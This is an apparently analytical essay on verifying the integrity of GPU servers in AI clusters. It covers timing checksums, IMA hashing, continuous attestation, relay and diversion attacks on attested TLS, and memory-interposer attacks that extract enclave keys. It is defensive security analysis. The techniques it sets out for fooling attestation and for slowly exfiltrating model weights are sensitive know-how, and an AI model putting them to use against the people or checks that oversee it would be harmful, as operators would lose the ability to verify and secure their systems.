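Some researchers tried to detect forged answers by their delay, without special hardware. The best-known schemes are SWATT (2004), for small embedded devices, and Pioneer (2005), for PCs. The verifier sends a nonce, and a short program on the host computes a checksum over its own code. If an intruder has changed the program, the altered version must either return the wrong checksum or do extra work to hide the change, which delays the answer.

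Write C(n) for the correct checksum, t₀ for the time an honest host needs, and j for the allowance the verifier makes for network delays. The verifier accepts an answer c that arrives after time t only if:

c = C(n) and t ≤ t₀ + j

An intruder therefore succeeds by computing C(n) with an added delay smaller than j.

Jakobsson (2018), in *Secure Remote Attestation*, recounts how an attack described by Glenn Wurster defeated every such scheme then available for processors with separate caches (small, fast memories that keep recently used content near the processor) for instructions and data. In this *data-substitution attack*, the processor gets the genuine program when it reads a memory address as data, but runs the intruder's program when it executes the code at that address. The intruder's program can then compute the checksum of the genuine one.

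Pioneer's checksum program was small enough to fit in L1, the processor's fastest cache, so the substitution could take place before the verifier started timing. It added nothing to the measured time.

Jonathon Giffin and colleagues replied with a program that modifies itself while it runs. If the processor reads one copy of the program but runs another, a change to one does not appear in the other, and the checksum comes out wrong. Jakobsson accepts that this works but considers it awkward, partly because malicious software also modifies itself.

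His own design, for which he had applied for a patent, makes the checksum program fill the larger and slower L2 cache. An intruder's extra code then has to push part of the genuine program out to main memory, and the processor must wait each time it fetches that part again. Jakobsson gives a penalty of at least 500 processor cycles for each L2 miss on a typical chip. With 4,000 misses, the delay is:

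4,000 × 500 / 3.4 billion cycles per second ≈ 0.6 milliseconds

He puts the gap at 0.5 milliseconds, about twice the normal variation on a local network, and concludes that a verifier on the same network could detect the attack. A longer checksum would widen the gap, because the delay from the misses would accumulate while the network variation would not grow.

The design has a harder problem in an AI cluster because its timing argument assumes that the compromised host works alone. If the intruder also controls a second machine, the host can forward the nonce to it, have it compute the checksum over a clean copy, and return the result. A message can cross a data centre's fast network and return in tens of microseconds, well within the margin that Jakobsson allows for a local network. To prevent this, the verifier would have to cut the host off from every other machine during the check.

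The verifier would also need to know t₀ for the exact processor, whose speed can vary with load and temperature. Jakobsson's design assumes that the L2 cache duplicates the contents of L1, which is not true of every server processor. A timing check is therefore more plausible for a small device with known hardware and a single cable than for a GPU server with more than a hundred processor cores and ten network cards.

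### Checks from outside the host

Thumann told Dark Reading that his tool would not fool a system that checked clients from a central point, such as a network intrusion detector. The second step of the argument does not apply to an observer outside the host, because the intruder does not control what the observer receives from other sources.

Network monitoring has the best record of detecting compromised hosts. In December 2023 the security firm Volexity discovered the first wave of attacks on Ivanti's gateways by noticing suspicious movement between machines on a customer's network, according to CISA, and the gateway's own checker was not involved.

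Hanna points out two limits of monitoring. The infected machine may attack others before anyone notices, and monitoring may never detect a rootkit or keystroke logger that generates no suspicious traffic. Intruders can also hide traffic among legitimate connections. In the 2025 attacks, one of their programs ran inside the gateway's own web service, picked out the intruder's messages and passed everything else along as normal. A scan for open ports would have found only the web service's usual port.

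Theft of model weights should be easier to notice, because the thief has to move a large file. But a thief could copy a 100 GB model over 30 days at about 0.3 megabits a second, which would be hard to detect by traffic volume in a busy cluster. Limiting the node's connections to a short list of destinations would work better than searching for large transfers.

Using the illustrative figures above, suppose every compromised host forges its report, and a network monitor flags half of the compromised hosts and 1% of the clean ones. Among hosts with a healthy report and no flag, 50 are compromised and about 9,605 are clean, so the monitor alone lowers the risk that such a host is compromised from 1.0% to about 0.5%.

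An operator can also start the host from a trusted disk and scan its drives without running any rootkit stored on them. Hanna warns that this misses rootkits in firmware, which load before the trusted system, and that regular scans of every machine cost too much for most organisations. An AI cluster could reduce the cost by scanning nodes between jobs.

If the node is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can read its memory while it runs, work out which programs are running, and compare them with the list the node reports. A rootkit that hides a program from tools inside the virtual machine may still leave it visible in memory. But the hypervisor has to interpret raw memory using the kernel's own data structures, which an intruder in that kernel can rearrange.

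Inspecting a machine from its hypervisor can't reveal that the hypervisor itself is compromised, and many AI jobs run directly on physical servers that have no hypervisor. The method doesn't work on confidential virtual machines.

A separate network processor can do some of this work on a physical server. It is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system, and software that the host does not run can see all the traffic through it. The card can also enforce the firewall rules. The operator then does not need the host to report that the firewall is on, because an intruder in the host's kernel cannot turn off rules that run on the card.

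A processor on a network card cannot see traffic that goes through another card or anything that stays inside the server. Some of these processors can read the host's memory, but like a hypervisor, they have to work out what the contents mean. The host's kernel also often helps decide which parts of memory a card may reach.

The operator has to protect the card's own firmware from the host. If administrators on the host can install new firmware on the card, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to do so too. A separate card also gives an outside inspector little help when the developer under inspection owns it, because the developer can reprogram the card as easily as the server.

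## Whether a proof taken at boot describes the running machine

A compromised kernel can report false information about its own state, but it cannot change a hash that the bootloader recorded before the kernel ran. However, measured boot records the GPU server's firmware, bootloader and kernel only at startup, and their registers keep the same values even if an intruder later modifies the copies of that software in memory. A fresh nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but a quote requested 20 days after boot still contains the values recorded at boot.

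### Time of check, time of use

In a *time-of-check to time-of-use* attack, an intruder changes a component after it has been checked but before anyone relies on the result. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues wrote in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* that researchers had paid these attacks too little attention. Kovah's team began to take them seriously after an outside group used several while trying to break the team's checking program.

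Suppose the operator attests the GPU server only at boot and restarts it every T = 30 days. An intruder who gets in t days after a restart has T − t days before the next proof. If every moment is equally likely, the average is:

T / 2 = 15 days

One intrusion in three lasts more than 20 days. Irregular restarts raise the mean exposure because more intrusions fall into the long intervals. It becomes E[T²] / (2E[T]), where T is the interval between restarts and E is the average over all intervals. If half the intervals last 10 days and half last 50, the mean interval is still 30 days, but the mean exposure rises to about 22 days.

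These figures also hold only if the next restart ends the intrusion. If the intruder altered a measured component, the new quote will show the change. If they changed only what was in memory, the restart removes the change and the quote is clean, so the operator never learns of the intrusion and the intruder can return through the same flaw. If they changed a file that no boot stage measures, the change survives the restart and the quote is still clean.

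Restarting a node and attesting it before each job replaces T with the length of the job. That works well for short jobs, but a training run that lasts weeks leaves nearly the same gap.

### Hashing files as the machine loads them

Linux can continue taking measurements after boot. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which Sailer and colleagues proposed in 2004, hashes files as the machine uses them. Before running a program, the kernel hashes its file, adds the hash and the file's name to a list, and extends a TPM register with the entry. The verifier receives the list with each quote. It replays the entries against the signed register value, as it does with the boot log, and looks up each hash in the operator's list of approved files.

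A policy determines which files the kernel hashes. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* describes a built-in policy that covers every program, shared library, kernel module and firmware file the machine loads, and every file that root, the administrator account, opens for reading.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested the performance overhead on rented physical servers by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that reads and runs many files. It reports no noticeable slowdown, but it plots the results on a logarithmic scale, where a slowdown of a few per cent would be hard to see. Keylime detected forbidden files in under a second and could then revoke the server's network and disk keys.

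The register makes it hard for an intruder to hide the evidence of an attack. Suppose someone with a stolen administrator password copies a rootkit installer to the server and runs it. Before the installer runs, the kernel adds its hash to the list and extends the register. The rootkit can then take over the kernel, delete the installer and remove its entry from the list, but it cannot undo the extension, so the list no longer replays to the signed value. To stay off the list, the intruder has to take over the kernel without loading any unapproved file that the policy covers.

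For example, a malicious request can exploit a flaw in the program that serves the model and make it run the intruder's instructions straight from memory. No file loads, so the kernel adds no entry to its log of loaded files. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which compares attestation tools with anti-cheat software for computer games, lists Keylime as lacking run-time memory inspection.

Interpreted code is a larger problem for AI servers, because engineers write most training and serving code in Python. When a user runs a script with the "python" command, the kernel hashes the Python interpreter, an approved program, and treats the script as data. Under the built-in policy, the kernel hashes the script only if root reads it. It never hashes code that a program downloads and runs without saving to disk. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss dynamically loaded scripts and code generated at run time,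 and they advise operators to also monitor how such programs behave.

The built-in policy also excludes pseudo-filesystems, which look like folders of files but are a way to read and change the kernel's settings. IMA can miss ordinary configuration files too, if root never reads them. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions a separate tool that Eckel and colleagues proposed for text files that IMA does not cover. The paper also lists several extensions of IMA since 2004, for example to handle containers, and notes that they all still depend on a correct kernel.

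The list also cannot prove what a file contains now. Keylime points out that the TPM does not check which program sends it an entry, so an intruder can append false ones. After altering a file, they could add an entry with the file's approved hash. A verifier that checked only each file's latest entry might accept this, but one that rejects any unapproved hash would still fail the server if the kernel had ever recorded the altered version.

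*PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that Ruffin and colleagues tested IMA with Keylime and found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation, while five weaknesses let attackers avoid detection. Generating the list of approved hashes automatically reduces both problems.

### Identity and safety

According to the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax*, a hash "is what uniquely identifies the file". A match proves that the server loaded the file the operator approved, but not that the file is safe. Its safety can change while the file stays the same.

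Suppose the operator approves version 2.4 of a network library in August, and in September the library's maintainers announce a serious flaw that version 2.5 fixes. In October, a server still running version 2.4 will pass the hash check unless someone has removed that version's hashes from the approved list. With a package list, the operator only has to raise the minimum version.

Spina and colleagues try to connect the two with a *software bill of materials*, a signed list of the components in a piece of software. Their verifier must check that each listed component is present at the listed version and that the server has loaded nothing else. They let each operator decide whether to compare the list with a database of known vulnerabilities, so a server could pass every mandatory check while running software with a published flaw.

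An inventory tool that reports version numbers cannot detect vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet, as Rowe notes in *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement*, and neither can a hash.

Hashes can also miss a change to the running firewall. At start-up, a root program reads the approved rules from a file, and IMA hashes the file. Later, an intruder with administrator rights deletes one rule using the standard firewall command. The command's hash matches because it is an approved program, and the rule changes only in the kernel's memory. The quote and the IMA log remain valid while the port is open. According to the kernel's *ima policy* reference, a policy can measure some "critical data", such as the state of the SELinux access-control system, but the built-in policy would not catch the missing rule. An ordinary collector that reads the current rules would find it at once.

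The next table compares what a verifier could learn about five changes after start-up, assuming that the kernel is intact and the collector honest.

| Change on the GPU server | Boot quote | IMA log | Collector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder runs an unapproved program from disk | No | Yes | Only if the collector looks for it |
| An approved package turns out to have a flaw | Only after the operator withdraws approval | Only after the operator withdraws approval | Yes, from the version number |
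| Someone deletes a firewall rule | No | No | Yes |
| The EDR agent crashes | No | No | Yes |
| A malicious request takes over the serving program in memory | No | No | Only if the EDR agent notices |

A relying party usually cares about a property, such as "this server has no known critical flaw", and has little use for the hashes. Poritz, and separately Sadeghi and Stüble, proposed *property-based attestation* for this reason. Coker, Guttman and colleagues developed a more general version in *Attestation: Evidence and Trust* (2008), a report for the US National Security Agency. The server sends its detailed measurements to an intermediary that both sides trust. The intermediary appraises them and signs a dated statement that the server has the property, and the relying party sees only that statement.

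One of their examples is an internet provider that wants to admit only safe computers. The customer doesn't want to reveal everything on the computer, so an antivirus company examines it and vouches for it to the provider. An AI developer under inspection could use the same arrangement, with an auditor as the intermediary. The intermediary has to translate hashes into properties and keep that translation up to date. In the earlier example, a statement from August that the server has no known critical flaw would be wrong by October.

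### Attesting the agent before believing it

Coker and colleagues set out five principles for attestation:

- *Fresh information*: evidence should reflect the running system as well as the files on its disk.
- *Comprehensive information*: measurement tools should be able to reach the machine's full internal state.
- *Constrained disclosure*: the machine's owner should control which measurements each appraiser receives.
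- *Semantic explicitness*: each claim should have a clear meaning, so that an appraiser can combine several claims about the same machine.
- *Trustworthy mechanism*: the appraiser should receive evidence that the attestation itself is reliable.

They accept that some systems cannot satisfy all five. A self-report is fresh and can cover a great deal, but it includes no evidence that it is reliable. A boot quote includes that evidence but is not fresh. Constrained disclosure matters for both, since a list of unpatched packages would help an attacker.

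An operator can combine the two kinds of evidence by attesting the program that writes the report and then accepting what it reports. On the GPU server, the verifier would first use the TPM quote to check the firmware, bootloader and kernel. It would then look in the IMA log for the hashes of the collector, its libraries and its settings. Only after these checks, it would ask the collector for the current packages, firewall rules and EDR status, and include a nonce to confirm that the answer is recent.

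Pendergrass, Clemens and colleagues (2017), in *Maat*, built a system around this idea. Maat chooses which measuring tools to run for each request, including ordinary administrative tools. The paper gives a firewall configuration and a recent virus scan as examples of evidence. One result can trigger another check. For instance, if the software inventory shows that a server has the Kerberos login system, Maat may need to measure its configuration. An appraiser can also accept a malware scan from one vendor's scanner and refuse another's.

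Advocates of self-reports and of measured boot can both accept this arrangement. The collector still reports on the running machine, and the quote gives the operator a reason to believe those reports. The strength of that reason depends on how well the collector is separated from the software it describes.

Coker and colleagues write, "One cannot simply ask a target about itself". They require a measuring tool that can read the target's state and whose own state is protected from the target. They criticised Trusted Network Connect, the Trusted Computing Group's framework for health reports, because its collectors share one area of memory, so a rogue collector can alter the others and misuse their credentials. Adding a TPM quote to such a report would show which collectors the machine loaded but would not stop one from changing another afterwards.

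The collector's answer also has to reach the verifier unchanged. The collector could include a hash of its answer in a quote, so that nobody on the network could replace it. But the TPM will sign a quote for any program that the kernel allows to use it, so an intruder who controls the kernel could get a false answer signed the same way. Keylime's agent avoids this problem because it only passes on evidence that the verifier can check itself. The verifier can't independently check a firewall report, so it has to trust the collector and the kernel the collector runs on.

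### Recent or deep

Rowe, a researcher at MITRE, worked out what an attacker has to do to defeat such layered checks. In his example, a company wants each computer to run a virus scan before it joins the network. The scanner depends on the kernel, which could hide infected files from it. The company therefore installs two tools in a separate virtual machine, one to report the scanner's version and one to inspect the running kernel for rootkits. A root of trust measures both tools at boot.

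The order of the checks matters. If the computer runs the virus scan before the kernel inspection, an intruder who took over the kernel months ago can hide the malware during the scan, then restore the kernel and pass the inspection. Rowe suggests that restoring a component may be easier than corrupting it. If the inspection comes first, this trick fails, because the intruder needs the kernel to be clean at the inspection and corrupt a moment later at the scan.

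His theorem generalises this. Write t for the thing the appraiser wants to know about, here the computer's files. Then define two sets:

D₁(t) = whatever measures t, plus the software it runs on

D₂(t) = D₁ of everything in D₁(t)

In the example, D₁ contains the scanner and the kernel, and D₂ contains the two tools that check them. Suppose the computer measures everything in D₁ before it measures t, and so on down to the root of trust, and no check reports a problem. If t is nevertheless corrupt, then at least one of these is true:

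- The attacker corrupted something in D₁ after its own check and before it measured t.
- The attacker corrupted something in D₂ at some earlier time.

The intruder must act either at the last moment or deeper in the system. The appraiser can leave less time for a last-moment attack by rejecting answers that take too long.

The same reasoning applies to the firewall collector on the GPU server. With a separate kernel inspector and measurements taken in the right order, an intruder in the kernel can no longer falsify reports for weeks without risking detection. Both kinds of attack remain possible under the theorem, however. A program can corrupt a kernel in a fraction of a second, and an intruder who knows the schedule can prepare it in advance. The inspector is measured only at boot, so a deep attack could have happened at any time since the last restart. The 15-day average then applies to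 the inspector, which should be harder to reach than the kernel.

Rowe's result rests on assumptions that many servers do not meet. He assumes that an uncorrupted tool always detects corruption, but a hash of selected kernel memory can miss it. He also assumes that no component depends on itself, directly or through others. If the kernel inspector is an ordinary program on the GPU server's own operating system, it measures the same kernel that runs it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such a cycle. Rowe calls these cycles surprisingly common in production systems. A companion paper of his shows that some ways of using a TPM let an attacker convince the appraiser that the checks ran in the right order when they did not.

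### A new proof every minute

MITRE's draft on continuous attestation is an attempt to put layered measurement into regular use. Rowe and Guttman are among its authors, and Guttman also co-wrote the 2008 principles. The draft covers workloads in TEEs and divides the evidence into three layers.

The *platform* layer covers the processor, its firmware and the start-up sequence. The *image* layer covers the software the operator meant to load, including container images, and the IMA record of what loaded at boot. Evidence for these two layers comes mainly from when the machine and its containers start. The *runtime* layer covers what happens next, and the draft recommends collecting evidence for it every 60 seconds by default. If any layer fails, the whole machine is no longer trusted, and Spina and colleagues recommend replacing it instead of repairing it while it runs.

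Some of the runtime evidence covers which programs start, which files IMA records, and which outside addresses the programs contact. The rest covers the kernel. When a program asks to open a file or list a folder, the kernel looks up the address of the routine that handles the request in a *system call table*. A rootkit can change an entry so that requests to list a folder go to its own code, which leaves out the intruder's files. The basic checks hash this table and a similar one for hardware signals, and compare the list of loaded kernel modules with an approved list.

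Spina and colleagues acknowledge a gap in these checks. Linux has legitimate debugging features, such as kprobes and ftrace, that attach code to almost any kernel function. An intruder can use them to redirect the kernel without changing either table or loading a module. To find such hooks, a tool has to list all the active ones and compare them with what the operator expects. The draft says that thorough implementations should do this and that the others must disclose the gap.

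With checks every 60 seconds, an intrusion that the checks can detect would go unnoticed for about 30 seconds on average, which is much better than 15 days. But a 400-gigabit network card could send out 100 GB in two seconds, so the operator still needs to limit where a node can send data.

IMA keeps a running log, so a program that starts and exits between checks still appears at the next check. A hash of the system call table describes only one instant, so an intruder could go undetected by installing a hook just after each check and removing it just before the next. Coker and colleagues therefore thought a fixed timer was not enough and wanted a remote party to be able to trigger a measurement. The draft also supports checks on demand.

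Checking at unpredictable times helps a good deal. If a hook is active for a share p of the time, n randomly timed checks will catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hook that is active 10% of the time, 60 checks give 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or about 99.8%. This holds only if the intruder can't detect a check in time to remove the hook, and an intruder in the kernel may well see the request arrive. Frequent checks across a large fleet also use more resources.

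Two of the three organisations that wrote the draft, Fr0ntierX and Invary, are companies. Invary says in *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* that its product implements the runtime layer. The draft also lists a deeper check of kernel memory, beyond the basic hashes, that needs a "specialized runtime integrity service", which Invary sells. The draft endorses no product, and the gap it describes is real, since Coker and colleagues described much of it in 2008. The companies' commercial interest is a reason for caution mainly about how much protection the runtime layer adds, and the draft gives no test results for that.

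### When run-time evidence becomes a self-report again

In the draft's design, an *appraiser* compares the evidence with the reference values, and a *publisher* sends the verdicts to the relying party. A compromised publisher, which the draft calls a "lying publisher", might hide a failure, replay an old pass or alter the evidence. The draft has three defences. The publisher forwards evidence that the TEE has signed and has no access to the signing keys. If the publisher stops sending verdicts, the relying party stops trusting the machine after a time limit, which the draft recommends setting to twice the interval, or two minutes by default. The verdicts also go into a public log that nobody can edit undetected, so a relying party can compare the log with what it received.

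These measures work against a publisher that misreports a correct verdict. They would not catch a false verdict from the appraiser, because it would arrive on time with a valid signature and match the public log. Spina and colleagues write elsewhere in the draft that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority". They propose hashing the appraiser's policy settings and including the hash in the evidence. That would reveal a change to the policy, but not a change an intruder made to the appraiser's code in memory.

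The appraiser is exposed because the draft places it on the machine it appraises, either inside the TEE or next to it. Spina and colleagues have good reasons for this, since it keeps the raw evidence private and a thorough kernel check may read gigabytes of memory, too much to send out every minute. But the draft permits two quite different versions of this arrangement.

In one version, the appraiser runs in a container that shares a virtual machine and kernel with the workload. An intruder who takes over that kernel can read the appraiser's memory and, if the signing key is there, use it. The hardware-backed signature shows which virtual machine produced the verdict, but the verdict is still a self-report and can be trusted only if the kernel has not been compromised.

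In the other version, the appraiser runs at a higher privilege level within the same virtual machine, which AMD's processors support. The appraiser can inspect the workload's kernel, but the kernel cannot alter the appraiser. This arrangement has no cycle, so Rowe's result can apply, and it meets Coker and colleagues' requirement for separation. An operator who buys "continuous attestation" should therefore check where the appraiser runs before considering how often it runs.

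IMA falls between the two. The kernel creates its log entries, so a compromised kernel can stop adding them, but it can't remove earlier entries from the cumulative hash in the TPM. The log is therefore good evidence up to the point of compromise. After that, the quotes remain valid even if the log is missing relevant entries.

A GPU server that runs jobs directly on its operating system, without virtual machines, has no such higher privilege level for an appraiser to run in. Copilot, a research system from 2004, used a separate card that read the host's memory, hashed key parts of the kernel and reported through its own port. Coker and colleagues praised its independence but noted that the card could not read the processor's registers, so it could not tell whether the memory it hashed was what the processor was running. It also could not coordinate its checks with the host, so it might read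 a structure halfway through a legitimate change and raise a false alarm.

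## Whether the hardware's signature can be trusted

A boot quote and a well-protected appraiser's verdict are both signed, and the verifier trusts them because only a genuine chip should hold the signing key. Some supporters of the technology doubt this. Hurst writes that he believes in confidential computing, but he concluded on Unmitigated Risk (2026) that its vulnerability record grows every year and that its hardware root of trust has "a demonstrated shelf life".

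A valid signature can mislead a verifier if the chip is in a different machine from the one the verifier is connected to, if someone has extracted the chip's key, if the chip's firmware has a flaw, or if the chip's maker is unreliable.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose a user's app tries to connect to an attested AI server but reaches an attacker's machine instead, and the attacker can also send requests to an uncompromised enclave elsewhere. The app sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the enclave, and the enclave returns an accurate report, which the attacker passes back to the app. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and every measurement matches, so the app sends the user's private text to the attacker.

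A relay attack, in which a compromised server passes off a healthy machine's quote as its own, requires a position on the network path and access to one healthy machine, but no laboratory equipment. Parno described the TPM version in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack. An operator who recorded each server's attestation key at enrolment can stop it, because the healthy machine's quote is signed with a different key. A cloud customer usually has no record of these keys and will accept a quote from any genuine chip that runs the right software.

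Many services try to solve this with *attested TLS*. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection opens with a *handshake*, in which the client sends a value gˣ and the server sends gʸ. Both sides can then compute the shared secret gˣʸ and derive the connection's keys from it, but an eavesdropper can't. With *intra-handshake attestation*, the server sends its report during the handshake and uses the report's free 64-byte field to tie the report to the connection.

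Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven choices for the contents of that field. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted can be written as follows:

If a client accepts a report that a server issued, the connection on which the client accepted it has the same secret as the connection on which the server issued it.

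A relay violates it because one report serves two connections with different secrets. None of the seven choices prevented this.

| Contents of the report's free field | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as first analysed |
| A separate attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No product named |
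| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard |

Contrast and Cocos AI are software for running confidential workloads, and the Consortium is an industry body.

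None of the seven choices includes a secret known only to the two ends of the connection. Nonces and public keys are not secret, and anyone who has the client's first message can compute the early exporter. When the field holds only a nonce, the attacker only has to forward it and doesn't need a stolen key.

The attack is much harder when a confidential virtual machine binds its report to the server's public key K using H(K || n). In TLS the server signs the handshake with the private key matching K, so an attacker needs that private key to reuse the report. Sardar and colleagues note that this key could leak through a bug, or that someone outside the enclave might hold it because they supplied it when the program started.

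They also graded how closely a report can be tied to a connection. The weakest tie is to gˣʸ, a stronger one is to the key that encrypts the handshake, and the strongest is to the key that encrypts the user's data. They concluded that attestation inside the handshake cannot achieve the strongest tie, because the server sends its report before the client has authenticated the server.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers, and the fixes

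Press coverage linked CVE-2026-33697 to the best-known products. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mentions it in the same sentence as Meta and Edgeless Systems. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has local access and that the attack is complex to carry out.

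The Cocos AI team accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, the developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain that their product makes a new key for every connection and that an attacker would have to extract it from the enclave. They write that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the enclave, but concede that its security depends entirely on this assumption, which earlier attacks on enclaves have broken. They add that the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's implementation without formal methods and did not find the relay.

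Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues first reported the problem in October 2025. Their September 2026 IETF draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, lists what happened next. The Consortium archived its prototype in July 2026, and the draft standard's writers withdrew their draft a day later. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on July 29 acknowledging that Contrast's attestation was open to relays. Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its components to a different design on September 4. According to the September draft, Contrast and Meta's product both remained vulnerable, even though Meta's updated specification had added the server's public key.

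The same draft's count of 14 published advisories overstates the relay problem. Three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases. The most severe advisory, for Contrast, concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images. One of the two critical Cocos AI entries is a programming error that let a client accept a report with an empty field. The findings support the conclusion that designs relying on a nonce alone failed outright, and that designs that included the server's key lacked a second safeguard.

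The proposed replacement is attestation after the handshake, when both sides already share authenticated keys. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies a way to do this. In a discussion recorded in the IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters raised the still-open question of how to stop an application from sending data before the check finishes. When that discussion took place, Sardar had formal results only for attestation before and during the handshake.

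*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called TLSLatch. It attests that the server's value gʸ originated inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. The application and its TLS library need no changes.

*PRA-TLS* ties evidence to a specific machine. Two protected programs on the same machine derive the same machine-specific key. One encrypts the verifier's nonce, and the other must decrypt it. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

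Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He recommends that an enclave prove itself before it receives any secrets. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells such a design, but his distinction is correct because a relay attack involves no forged signature. Better protocols can therefore fix the flaw without new chips.

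### Taps on the wires

Someone who can open the server can also tap the few motherboard wires that connect a separate TPM chip to the processor. In 2024 the researcher known as stacksmashing used a device costing about $10 to read a disk-encryption key from the same kind of wires in a laptop in under a minute. The TPM had correctly released the key after a good boot, but sent it unencrypted.

Listening in this way defeats sealing but does not expose the TPM's signing key. A device that can alter the traffic is worse for attestation. In 2018, Jeremy Boone of the security firm NCC Group demonstrated one called TPM Genie, which can replace a measurement before the TPM receives it. A server with the intruder's bootloader could therefore still end with f47a in its register, and the TPM would sign that value.

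The TPM specification lets software encrypt and authenticate its exchanges with the chip, and Linux added this protection for the kernel's own use of the TPM in 2024. A TPM built into the processor has no exposed wires, but it shares the processor's weaknesses. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of AMD's built-in TPM after a few hours of physical access to the machine.

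Enclaves have a similar problem with memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, but a device placed between them, called an *interposer*, can record or redirect the ciphertext. Researchers published one such attack in 2024 and three more in 2025. In the table, SGX is Intel's older enclave technology, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

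| Attack | Equipment | What it broke | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10, to alter a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP, including its attestation | AMD issued a firmware update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50, DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD treat it as out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000, DDR4 | Intel SGX, including its signing key | Intel treats it as out of scope |
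| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, DDR5 | Signing keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines | Intel and AMD treat it as out of scope |

All four attacks need physical access to the server or its memory modules, as well as control of the host's software. These requirements rule out a stranger on the internet, but not a data centre technician working with a dishonest administrator.

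The three 2025 attacks have a common cause, according to an Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The processors use *deterministic* encryption for memory. With key k, address a and data d, the ciphertext is:

C = E(k, a, d)

The same data at the same address always produces the same C, so an observer learns when a value repeats, and an attacker can put back an old ciphertext that will still decrypt. *Probabilistic* encryption prevents both by adding a value r that changes with every write:

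C = E(k, a, r, d)

The processor then has to store r for every block of memory and protect it from tampering. Intel's early SGX processors did this, but they could protect at most a few hundred megabytes. An AI server needs hundreds of gigabytes or more, so chipmakers chose speed and capacity over protection from interposers.

GPU memory is harder to tap because it is in the same package as the GPU. TEE.fail affects NVIDIA's confidential computing indirectly, through the CPU's part of the proof. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a false statement that a protected virtual machine is running and attach a genuine report from a real GPU. Deriving the GPU's nonce from the virtual machine's key, as Spina and colleagues recommend, would not expose the forgery, because the forger chooses that key.

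Intel and AMD say their products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. Sardar and colleagues therefore list no CVE number for WireTap or TEE.fail. Their draft compares severity scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field, but it includes these two attacks without scores, so the comparison cannot rank them.

Buyers could easily have missed the exclusion. The Ars Technica article quotes NVIDIA claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Meta made a similar claim, paraphrasing the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Anthropic wrote that the enclave it was considering for chat data included protections against physical attacks.

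Researchers have continued to find flaws. Sardar and colleagues list Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked, all described in 2026 papers. All three have severity scores from 4.0 to 5.9 and, unlike the two unscored attacks, at least one CVE number each.

### How one extracted key endangers others

According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world can redirect a customer's connection to a compromised machine without tapping the victim's server. The draft calls this a *diversion attack*. The attacker signs the report with the stolen key, whereas in a relay a healthy machine signs it.

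The attacker could therefore buy one server, extract its key in private, and use the key against customers of a data centre they have never entered. They would still have to redirect the customers' connections, which is routine for a network insider.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, reports diversion attacks on Intel's method for attested TLS and on the draft standard that its writers later withdrew. A newer IETF draft traces the problem to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier.

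A simple calculation shows how much an identifier can help. Suppose each chip's key has leaked with probability q, independently of the others, and the verifier accepts N chips. The chance that an attacker has at least one usable key is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If the probability q that a given chip's signing key has leaked is one in a million, and leaks are independent, a verifier that accepts any of a million chips has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one whose key has leaked. Accepting only 1,000 listed chips lowers that chance to about 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and the 63% understates the risk because an attacker who buys a suitable server can make a leak certain.

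The chipmakers can revoke a leaked key's certificate, but only after someone reports the leak. A key extracted through an interposer produces normal signatures, even from a machine with the latest firmware. Accepting only chips on an approved list works before anyone knows of a theft. However, Sardar and colleagues record a question from IETF discussions about how the relying party, here a cloud customer, would obtain the list of legitimate chip identifiers.

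*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines. The customer would then check that the machine is genuine and that it belongs to a named organisation with good physical security. A key stolen from elsewhere would lack the endorsement. *TEE Anchor* also presents this as a defence against relays, since the evidence could only come from a machine where physical attacks are infeasible. However, the customer has to trust the organisation's guards and technicians, which enclaves were partly meant to make unnecessary.

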